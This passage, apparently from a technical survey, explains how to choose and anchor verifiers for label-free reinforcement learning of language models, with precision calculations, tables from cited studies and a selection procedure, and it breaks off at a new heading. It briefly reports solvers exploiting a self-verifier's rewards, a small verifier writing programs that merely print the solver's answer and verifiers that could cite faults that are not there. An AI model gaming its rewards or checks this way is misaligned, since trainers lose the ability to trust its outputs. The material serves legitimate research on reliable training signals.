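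Negative-only training can also become unstable, because a rejection doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Xu and colleagues warn that long runs can make the model's outputs increasingly random. They limited training to 150 steps, monitored output entropy, and evaluated the last checkpoint saved before any divergence.

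## Choosing a checker whose errors differ from the solver's

Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time and a verifier approves 90% of its correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier approves 36 of the 40 correct ones. If it also approves 60% of the wrong ones, another 36 get through, and half of what it approves is wrong. If it approves only 20% of the wrong ones, 12 get through, and a quarter of what it approves is wrong.

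The share of approved solutions that are correct is the verifier's precision. If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of correct solutions approved and f the share of wrong ones approved, precision is

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Precision is higher than the solver's accuracy whenever t is greater than f, that is, whenever J is positive. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, learning speed also depends on J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the checker approves 20% of wrong solutions instead of 60%, J rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and training initially moves towards the correct solutions about twice as fast.

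### Why overall accuracy misleads

Verifiers with the same accuracy can have very different precision, which is the share of approved solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 40% of the time, a verifier that approves every correct solution and half of the wrong ones is 70% accurate and has 57% precision. A verifier that approves a quarter of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but has 100% precision.

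A verifier's accuracy also rises when the solver improves, even if the verifier stays the same. A verifier that approves 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones is 60% accurate on a solver that is right 40% of the time, and 85% accurate on one that is right 90% of the time. Yet keeping only the solutions it approves raises the share that are correct by ten points in the first case and by only three in the second.

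A positive average J can hide problems where J is negative. If the verifier approves 60% of wrong solutions on every problem, J is 0.3 on each and training should help on all of them. If it instead approves all wrong solutions on 60 problems out of 100 and none on the other 40, the average J is still 0.3, but J is −0.1 on those 60 problems and training makes the model worse at them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that earlier models of noisy rewards assume independent errors, which leaves out this kind of concentration. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found it in practice, in a set of program tests that were too lenient but had a positive J overall. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs, which were concentrated on certain tasks.

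### Testing on the solver's own errors

A verifier's score on wrong solutions from other sources may not predict its score on the solver's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 solvers and found that errors become harder to detect as the solver gets stronger. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to reject. To test the verifier, a trainer should sample fresh solutions from the current solver, because solutions collected before training contain many easy errors that the solver no longer makes.

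A model is also worse at judging its own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a verifier accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

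Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem, because models that answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a narrower check, the model compared its answer with a rival, worked out what visible feature would distinguish them, and then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. False acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about mathematics. But the narrower check works much like substituting x = −1 into the bracket equation.

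### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the generation-verification gap to measure how much a solver could learn from a verifier. The gap is the solver's expected accuracy after its solutions are reweighted by the verifier's scores, minus its accuracy before. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and is right three times, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier approves two correct solutions and one wrong one, so 66.7% of the approved solutions are right and the gap is 6.7 points. Dividing the gap by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of about 17%.

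The definition compares solutions within each problem before averaging, which suits GRPO. Suppose the solver always gets the easy problems right and the hard ones wrong, and a verifier approves every solution to the easy problems and rejects every solution to the hard ones. The verifier's precision over the whole set is 100%, but all solutions to the same problem get the same reward, so the solver learns nothing.

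Song and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from base models of several families. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of checking, so they couldn't usefully grade themselves. With the more stable ways of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used for pre-training. The researchers also let Qwen-2 models of different sizes score one another's solutions to grade-school word problems, with these gaps in percentage points:

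| Solver | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.64 | +2.36 | +5.06 | +21.60 |
| 1.5B | +0.10 | +2.78 | +3.79 | +15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | +1.55 | +1.97 | +5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | +0.67 | +1.04 | +2.28 |

A larger verifier nearly always helps more, and a larger solver benefits less from verification, partly because it makes fewer errors. All the models in the table belong to one family, so the results show the value of a more capable verifier but not of a less similar one.

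The gap also depends on the task. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, but the gap stayed below one point at every size. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, the smaller Qwen-2 models had no gap. The 72B model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but checking its own answers added 17.0 points. Self-checking therefore helps on an easily checked task only if the model can carry out the check.

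One model can also check solutions in several ways. Song and colleagues asked Qwen-1.5 7B for a probability that the solution was correct, a reasoned yes-or-no verdict, and a reasoned score. The correlations between these judgements were only 0.18 to 0.39, and keeping only solutions that passed several checks generally widened the gap. This is an easy improvement, but checks with low correlation over all solutions could still miss the same mistake.

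### When improvement should stop

When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on solutions the models had generated and approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe such a run with two equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They measure the solver by its uncertainty, U_s, which is the average negative log-probability of a response it samples. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for a response chosen from several. The model chooses this response by scoring the candidates, discarding those with low scores and keeping the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. Training then raises the probability of the chosen responses.

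The gap, G = U_s − U_v, drives both changes:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap between them drives that improvement. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where both stop improving.

For example, suppose U_s starts at 50 and U_v at 40, α is twice β, and b/k is 2. The gap has to shrink from 10 to 2, so U_s falls by 16 to 34 and U_v falls by 8 to 32. If a better verifier had started at 39, U_s would have ended at 32, so a small initial advantage for the verifier can bring the solver a larger final gain.

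Exponential curves closely fitted ten epochs of training on Phi-4-mini (R² above 0.9), so a trainer could use the first few epochs to estimate how much change remains. The mathematical model also predicts that a fixed amount of outside data helps about equally whenever it arrives. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some chosen responses with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Final accuracy varied by at most 2.2 points depending on whether these responses were added early, late or evenly throughout training. Compared with training without them, they raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH by an average of 3.4 points but lowered it by 0.8 points on the grade-school problems, where they had not improved the verifier.

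This model's weakness is that it measures capability by uncertainty, not correctness. In the bracket example, the solver gives −1, 5 and 10/3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the uncertainty over its final answers is 0.80. If training makes it always answer −1, uncertainty falls to zero, which counts as an improvement under this model, but accuracy falls from 20% to zero. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on MATH. But the equations could fit a run that settles on wrong answers just as well. They predict when the solver will stop changing, which is useful for planning compute but isn't evidence that the verifier judges answers correctly.

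### Same model, same family or another family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared solvers and verifiers among 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks ranging from mathematics and Sudoku to factual questions. Each verifier reasoned about a problem and a proposed solution, then judged the solution correct or incorrect. They define verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, so the verifiers in the opening example have gains of 10 and 35 points. To test this measure, they had 12 models check one another's solutions, resampling each solution up to ten times until the verifier approved one. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

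For the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gains from checking were largest on another family's solutions, smaller on solutions from their own family, and very small on their own solutions. Better solvers also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to widen the gap between self-checking and checking other families. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 solvers by 35.4 points on average, but lowered their gain from self-checking and raised their gain from checking other families.

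One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. An extra check by the same model would then find few remaining errors. This may also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older base models, found that larger models gained more from checking themselves.

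The other explanation is that the solver and verifier solve problems in similar ways. Lu and colleagues converted both models' solutions to the same problems into vectors and measured how close they were, for 24 pairs within model families and 108 across families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's. For pairs across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

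They repeated the analysis, measuring similarity by the log-probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. The share of wrong answers accepted again rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.238 within families and 0.459 across them. The slope for verifier gain was +0.043 within families and −0.183 across them. So there is good evidence that more similar verifiers accept more wrong answers, but not that choosing the least similar model within a family improves the result.

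The comparison of families probably overstates the benefit of an unrelated verifier. A strong Qwen3 verifier checks many weaker solvers in other families, and their errors are easier to catch. Family names are also a poor guide to which models are related, since the study's DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if they are individually accurate. Two strong models from different companies may therefore still make overlapping errors.

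The overlap in errors can be low, however. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether long tasks met written requirements. Their sets of wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. Models with similar overall scores can therefore make quite different errors, which is a reason to measure overlap instead of guessing it from who developed them.

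A simple measure of error overlap is the share of the solver's wrong answers that the candidate verifier also gives when it solves the same problems. If the solver makes 100 errors and the candidate repeats 40 of them exactly, the candidate will probably approve most of those 40. On multiple-choice problems, some matches will be due to chance.

Self-checking can still help on problems where the solver's answers are split. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* found that when the leading answer had few votes, labels chosen by self-checking were more accurate than labels chosen by majority vote, by over five points at the peak. The advantage was close to zero when the leading answer had a medium or high share of the votes, so self-checking offers little protection when a large majority of the solver's answers agree on the same wrong result.

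### Running a program

A program can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the solver's confidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes T³RL, which adds such evidence to a majority vote. For each solution, a verifier writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, the solution gets more than one vote (five in the best setting).

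In the bracket example, seven solutions answer −1 and two answer 5. If the programs confirm only the two correct solutions, 5 wins by ten votes to seven. But if one program also confirms a solution with the slip, −1 gets eleven votes and wins. Accurate programs therefore matter most when the wrong majority is large.

T³RL beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. On AMC and MATH-500 the gains were 1.1 to 3.0 points. They were often larger on AIME 2024, although its 30 problems make the scores less certain:

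| Solver | Plain voting | Solver writes the programs | Separate coding model writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solves only 1.7% of these problems, so it can't have passed on much mathematical knowledge. For Llama and Qwen3-4B, nearly all the gain remains when the solver writes its own programs, which suggests running code matters more than using a separate model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the coding model's verdicts without an interpreter raised accuracy to 18.3%, and running the programs raised it to 20.8%.

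With 64 solutions per problem, T³RL used 61% more tokens than plain voting and took about a quarter more time. With 16 solutions, it reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than plain voting with 64. Using compute for checks worked better here than using it for more votes. The benefit was largest on logic puzzles, where the verifier translated each puzzle into formal constraints for the Z3 solver. Training with T³RL raised accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training with plain voting lowered it to 48.6%.

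If the verifier misreads the problem in the same way as the solver, the program it writes will confirm the mistake, even though the interpreter runs that program correctly. The verifier also receives the solver's reasoning as a hint and may copy a wrong step from it. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often skipped the calculation and wrote a program that printed the solver's answer. With that verifier, average accuracy ended at 14.3%, below the 15.7% from plain voting. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter coding model gave the right verdict only about 73% of the time, which is why giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed one.

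### Scoring by another model's probabilities

Programs can't check most open-ended writing. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward such responses using the log-probabilities that a frozen verifier, usually from a different model family, assigns to their tokens. Responses with higher probability get more reward, and GRPO trains the solver on these rewards. The verifier only has to process each response, not generate a verdict, but it takes up memory throughout training.

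Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with different verifiers and had two larger models compare its responses with those of the untrained version. A score of 50% would mean no improvement:

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, another family | 70.0% |

The win rate with random weights shows that part of the gain does not depend on the verifier's knowledge. The best verifier was also much larger than the solver, so its seven-point lead over self-scoring may come from its capability as much as from its different family. A larger Qwen verifier brought no further gain, which suggests that family matters, but a Gemma verifier with 270 million parameters was among the least useful, so capability seems to matter too. A trainer probably needs a verifier that is both capable and from a different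 family than the solver.

This reward favors responses to which the verifier assigns a high probability, even if they are wrong. If both models have learned the same popular misconception, training will reinforce it. Over a long run, the solver may also drift towards the verifier's style. Gorbett and Shirazi didn't see this drift, but they trained only solvers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and didn't test long runs. These risks may be acceptable for human-preference or instruction-following tasks, but for mathematics a program is the better checker.

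### When the solver can check itself

Self-checking works best when checking an answer is much simpler than finding it. He et al. tested this on Countdown in their study of how far label-free training can scale. In this puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, it has to search for a combination such as 3 × 5 + 9, but checking that expression takes only two operations.

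The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Rewards based on the model's own verdicts led to much higher accuracy than rewards for confident responses. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the solver seemed to be exploiting the verifier, then recovered and stayed above 50%. True performance rose throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

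The method needs no second model, but the solver has to generate a verdict for every solution. The method's success also depends on how the check is worded. The instruction-tuned model did well with both prompts He and colleagues tried, while the base model of the same size worked with only one. The solver and verifier can still share errors. If the model calculates 17 × 4 as 58, it may make that mistake in both roles. If it misapplies the rules, it may approve an expression that uses a number twice.

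The Countdown results are good evidence that self-grading can work without labels, but the task is unusually favourable, and a few lines of code would check the same expressions exactly. Self-checking is likely to work less well on chemistry questions, where the verifier often needs the same knowledge as the solver. Sci-CoE's results, for instance, depended heavily on its much larger outside judge.

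### A procedure for choosing

A trainer can compare candidates with a few hundred problems that have known answers and resemble the training problems:

1. Look for a check that a program can run, such as substituting the answer, executing code or testing constraints. If a model has to write the program, test the model and program together.
2. Sample solutions from the current solver, and mark which wrong answers win the majority vote on their problem.
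3. Have each candidate judge the same solutions. Include the solver itself, a more capable model from another family, and a program if one is available.
4. For each candidate, record the share of correct solutions approved and the share of wrong ones approved, with a separate figure for wrong answers that won the vote. Calculate J problem by problem where there are enough solutions.
5. Reject any candidate that approves winning wrong answers about as often as correct ones. Among the rest, compare the gain with the cost per solution, and repeat the test when the solver has changed noticeably.

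If a checker is tested on 100 wrong solutions, each from a different problem, a measured approval rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. That sample is large enough to distinguish 20% from 60%, but not reliably from 30%. Taking many solutions from a few problems would make the estimate less certain, because wrong solutions to the same problem tend to have similar errors.

Measuring verifiers separately on wrong answers that won the vote can change which one to choose. Suppose the solver produces 40 correct solutions, 40 scattered errors, and 20 errors that won the vote on their problems. Verifier A approves 95% of the correct solutions, no scattered errors, and every winning error. Verifier B approves 70% of the correct solutions and 30% of both kinds of error. A has higher accuracy (78% vs. 70%) and precision (66% vs. 61%). But on the problems where a wrong answer won,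 J (the approval rate for correct solutions minus the rate for winning errors) is −0.05 for A and +0.40 for B, so A would reinforce the winning errors and B would weaken them.

If the trainer can run both checkers, requiring both to approve a solution may be best. If their errors are independent, the pair approves 66.5% of correct solutions, none of the scattered errors and 30% of the winning errors. Precision rises to 82%, and J on the problems with a winning error is +0.37, almost as high as for B alone.

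## Anchoring the training to labelled answers

Anchoring means using problems with known answers to tie the solver's or verifier's reward to correctness. In the bracket example, training with a stored correct answer would reward the correct solutions instead of the slip that wins the vote. This would still hold if the slip spread from seven solutions in ten to nine, because the stored answer does not change with the model's answers.

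Ding calculates that with two possible answers and three votes, the average push towards the correct answer is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is that answer's probability. With a true label, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is always positive.

Labels can also help on problems that have none, because all problems train the same weights. Suppose a family of problems invites the same slip, the model solves each of them with probability p, and an update on one problem affects the whole family equally. If a share q of the family has labels and votes decide the rest, the average push is proportional to

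p(1 − p)[q + (1 − q)(2p − 1)]

This favours the correct answer if q is greater than (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p). Labelling 17% of the family is enough at p = 0.4, but 38% is needed at p = 0.2. With many votes per problem instead of three, the required share approaches 50% for any p below 0.5. In practice, updates carry over only partly, so the true figures are probably higher.

The share of labels that matters is the share among problems that invite the slip. A trainer who labels 20% of all problems, but only easy ones, may have labelled almost none of these. Once p passes 0.5, the votes also favour the correct answer, so the labels may be needed only for a while. The trainer therefore also has to decide which problems to label, and whether to use the labels before self-training or throughout it.

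### Labels before self-training

Sci-CoE first trains both the solver and the verifier on 4,000 questions with known answers, 1,000 each from physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The rule for rewarding checks is the same as in the later stage, except that a solution counts as correct if it matches the known answer. In the bracket example, using the known answer changes the reward for the substitution check from −0.5 to +1.

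He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without the labelled stage and with two sizes of it. None of these runs used the added rewards for central and varied checks, so comparing the last three rows isolates the effect of anchoring:

| Version | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Correct out of 198 | MMLU-Pro (%) | UGPhysics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.62 | 122 | 63.19 | 31.76 |
| No labelled stage | 58.08 | 115 | 63.00 | 31.61 |
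| 400 labels | 62.12 | 123 | 63.36 | 31.79 |
| 4,000 labels | 63.13 | 125 | 63.27 | 32.07 |

After training without labels, the model answered seven fewer GPQA-Diamond questions correctly than before. That alone is weak evidence of harm, and on the two larger benchmarks its score fell by less than 0.2 points. But the run without labels scored lowest on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the labels helped. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because He and colleagues attribute the 400-label result to the labelled stage, and the 400-label run may have skipped the unlabelled stage.

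Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred labels. Using ten times as many added two correct answers on GPQA-Diamond and changed the other scores by less than 0.3 points. The labelled stage made the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, worse. It answered seven fewer GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, and He et al. suspect that part of the training material was too hard. If none of a model's solutions to a problem is correct, they all earn 0, so the solver can't learn from the label which of them to prefer.

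A labelled stage has to make the correct answer the most likely one before it ends, since nothing corrects the votes afterwards. In the earlier problem, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35. If training on labels raises the correct answer to 0.40 and lowers the wrong one to 0.36, later votes will tend to favour the correct answer and raise its probability further. If it only raises the correct answer to 0.37 and lowers the wrong one to 0.39, the wrong answer will still tend to win the vote, and self-training will probably undo the gain.

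### Labels throughout the run

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps labelled problems in the training set throughout. A solution to a labelled problem is rewarded if it matches the known answer, and a solution to an unlabelled problem is rewarded if it matches the majority answer. This mixed reward did little by itself. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 1,000 labelled problems alone, and 39.2% when 3,000 unlabelled problems were added.

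TraPO therefore uses the labelled problems to choose among the unlabelled ones. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), it records the share of solutions that are correct for each labelled problem and the share that match the majority answer for each unlabelled problem. After several epochs of training on labelled problems only, it compares each unlabelled problem's sequence of shares with the average labelled sequence. It then trains on the unlabelled problems with the most similar sequences and includes them in the average from then on. The idea is that if the model is really learning to solve a problem, its results should improve at a similar pace to those on problems with verified answers.

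With this selection, accuracy rose to 42.6%. Using fewer pseudo-labels explains only a little of the gain. When Yang and colleagues kept 30% of the unlabelled problems, choosing them at random gave 39.7% and choosing them with TraPO gave 41.8%. They also varied the number of labels and the number of unlabelled problems for each label, with these average accuracies:

| True labels | Labels alone | 1 unlabelled per label | 3 unlabelled per label | 7 unlabelled per label |
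|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | – | – | – | 39.7 |
| 250 | – | – | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| 500 | – | 39.1 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| 1,000 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 42.6 | – |
| 2,000 | – | 43.8 | – | 44.1 |
| 4,000 | 43.1 | – | 45.6 | – |
| 8,000 | – | 45.9 | – | – |
| 45,000 | 45.5 | – | – | – |

For a fixed number of labels, adding unlabelled problems helped every time. With the total held at 16,000 problems, going from 4,000 to 8,000 labels added only 0.3 points. Three repeats of the 1,000-label run varied by about 0.4 points, so differences of that size mean little.

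Yang and colleagues emphasise that training with 4,000 labels did as well as training with 45,000. The average scores were tied, but the fully labelled run scored higher on AIME 2024 and AMC, even though the abstract reports that the 4,000-label run won on every benchmark. They also used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint of each run, which would normally require more labels.

The selection rule has a weakness, because a wrong answer that steadily gains votes produces the same kind of sequence as a correct one. Suppose the labelled problems average 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over four epochs, while the vote share of a wrong majority answer grows from 0.4 to 0.7 in equal steps. TraPO compares the sequences by cosine similarity, which is 0.999 here, out of a maximum of 1.

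The published cut-off would also reject very few problems. TraPO accepts the most similar 10% of problems and any others with a similarity of at least 0.4. With eight rollouts, the majority answer has at least an eighth of the votes, and any sequence of such shares would have a similarity of at least 0.47 to the labelled average in this example. Such a loose cut-off is hard to reconcile with the large effect of selection in the experiments, so anyone adopting the method should check which rule the released code applies.

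*GeoMin* (2026), a later method, learns from labelled problems how the features of correct and incorrect rollouts differ, then uses the difference to judge self-generated rewards. With 10% of the labels, it also did better than fully labelled training.

Human examples can guide the questions as well as the rewards. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, in which the model generates its own training questions from a few human examples and a curriculum adjusts the solver's training. R-Few approaches or surpasses the performance of comparable systems while using only 1–5% as much human data, or less. The examples help keep the training from drifting. But the majority answer to a well-posed question can still be wrong, so the training still needs answers known to be correct.

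### Which problems to label

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause the collapse of label-free training. They trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run used true answers and another used majority votes. A third used majority votes but masked every problem where the vote was wrong, so those problems had no effect on the weights. The run with plain votes improved and then deteriorated quickly, while the masked run stayed stable. Masking requires the true answer to every problem, so it isn't a practical method. But the result shows that removing the wrong votes can prevent the collapse, even without replacing them with correct answers.

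Some wrong votes do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the corrective advantage gap (CAG), which is the distance between the advantages the rollouts would get from the true answer and those they get from the vote. To calculate it, take the difference for each rollout, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. If the vote is wrong and at least one of the G rollouts is correct, this works out as

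CAG = √(2G(1 + √(ac / ((1 − a)(1 − c)))))

where a is the share of rollouts with the winning answer and c the share with the correct one. For groups of ten:

| Winning answer | Correct rollouts | CAG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 7 votes | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong, with 9 votes | 1 | 6.3 |
| Wrong, with 7 votes (the bracket slip) | 2 | 5.9 |
| Wrong, with 2 votes | 1 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, with 9 votes | 0 | 3.2 |
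| Wrong, with 10 votes | 0 | 0 |

If nine rollouts agree on a wrong answer and one is correct, the advantages computed from the vote are exactly the opposite of the true ones. If all ten give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero whether the reward comes from the vote or the answer key. The measure therefore favours problems where the model sometimes finds the correct answer but a wrong one wins the vote, and gives no priority to mistakes the model makes every time.

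Since calculating the CAG requires the true answer, Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate the CAG before they obtain a label. In their method, CARE, the classifiers use the spread of answers, the lengths of the rollouts and the model's hidden states. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct. CARE trains on the majority answers with the highest estimates, and makes weaker updates where the estimate is lower. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are correct, which gives an expected CAG. CARE obtains labels for the problems with the highest expected CAG and drops the rest. It then uses the new labels to help train the classifiers.

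With labels on 20% of the problems in each batch, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | Votes only | Random labels, votes on the rest | Labels by true CAG, votes on the rest | CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

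Labelling randomly chosen problems brought no average benefit over training on votes alone, much as in TraPO's simple mix. The model still trained on votes for four-fifths of the problems, whether or not those votes were correct. Random selection, the two uncertainty-based methods and selection by true CAG all did better when the researchers discarded the votes and trained only on the labelled problems.

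Dropping doubtful votes probably explains why CARE beat even a selection based on the true CAG. For the two larger models, CARE used labels for 20% of the problems and votes for 25%, and dropped the other 55%. On a set of logic puzzles, it kept no votes for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. That model reached 21.0%, compared with 20.9% when every puzzle had a label and 3.6% with votes alone.

The 20% budget is a share of visits to problems, not of distinct problems. The mathematics runs went through the training set twice, so CARE could have requested labels for up to 40% of the problems. A trainer who pays once for each labelled problem would need to budget for that larger share.

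### Labels for the verifier

A known answer can help train the verifier even when it doesn't help train the solver. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, GRPO gives the solver no learning signal. The verifier can still learn from them, because the known answer shows that each should be judged "incorrect". Soft-SVeRL uses labelled verdicts to train its verifier in this way.

A correct verdict doesn't show the verifier where the mistake is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions to teach the verifier to locate mistakes. One copy of a model receives the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, while another receives only the problem and the attempt. The informed copy has the easier task because it can compare the two solutions. The other copy writes a verdict and an explanation, and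 training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the informed copy. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier no longer needs reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a loop where it comments on a solution and the solver revises that solution, up to 20 times. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in earlier sampling, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%. Training the verifier on correct verdicts alone helped only marginally on the mathematics problems, so the way the known answers were used mattered a great deal.

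In one of their examples, a sequence begins with the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2,020. The solver assumed the limit was the average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010, but the correct answer is 1347. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, while the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption. The trained verifier's explanations aren't always sound. On a problem about a slow watch, it rejected a wrong answer partly because the solver had calculated an elapsed time of 140 hours, but the verifier then gave 140 hours as the correct time itself.

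There is only indirect evidence that such a verifier could supply rewards without an answer key. Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver with the verifier's feedback, but still based the solver's reward on the true answers. The solver's accuracy on first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the less difficult set.

*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a verifier trained on few labels to select new training data. A small classifier judges the model's reasoning, a filter removes uncertain judgements, and the model trains on the accepted reasoning by ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics problems and questions about images, the results were comparable to using 10 to 15 times as many labels. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) combined rewards from known answers with a judge model's scores and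 found that the known answers made training on the scores more stable.

### Expert grades for proofs

A proof has no final answer to look up, so the label has to be an expert's grade. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a random sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to predict these grades, and its reward was lower the further its grade was from the expert's.

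With this reward alone, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while citing a fault that wasn't there. So the experts also graded the verifier's written analyses. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in grading proofs. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the analyses improved.

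Automatic grades gradually replaced the experts' grades, and did so completely in the last two rounds of training. The system generates several analyses of a proof. When an analysis reports a fault, repeated runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade are upheld, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault is upheld, it gets a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

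Self-confirmation can return through the proofs that get a 1. Extra analyses catch only the flaws that the verifier misses by chance. If the verifier consistently misses a type of flaw, proofs with that flaw will enter the training data as examples of perfect work. A trainer using this scheme should keep sending experts a random sample of the proofs that get a 1.

The reward gives the solver an incentive to report its own errors. The solver writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof determines 76% of the reward and the assessment 24%. If the proof is fatally flawed, the solver can still receive up to 0.24 for describing the faults accurately, but it receives nothing if it gives the proof full marks.

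### What labels can miss

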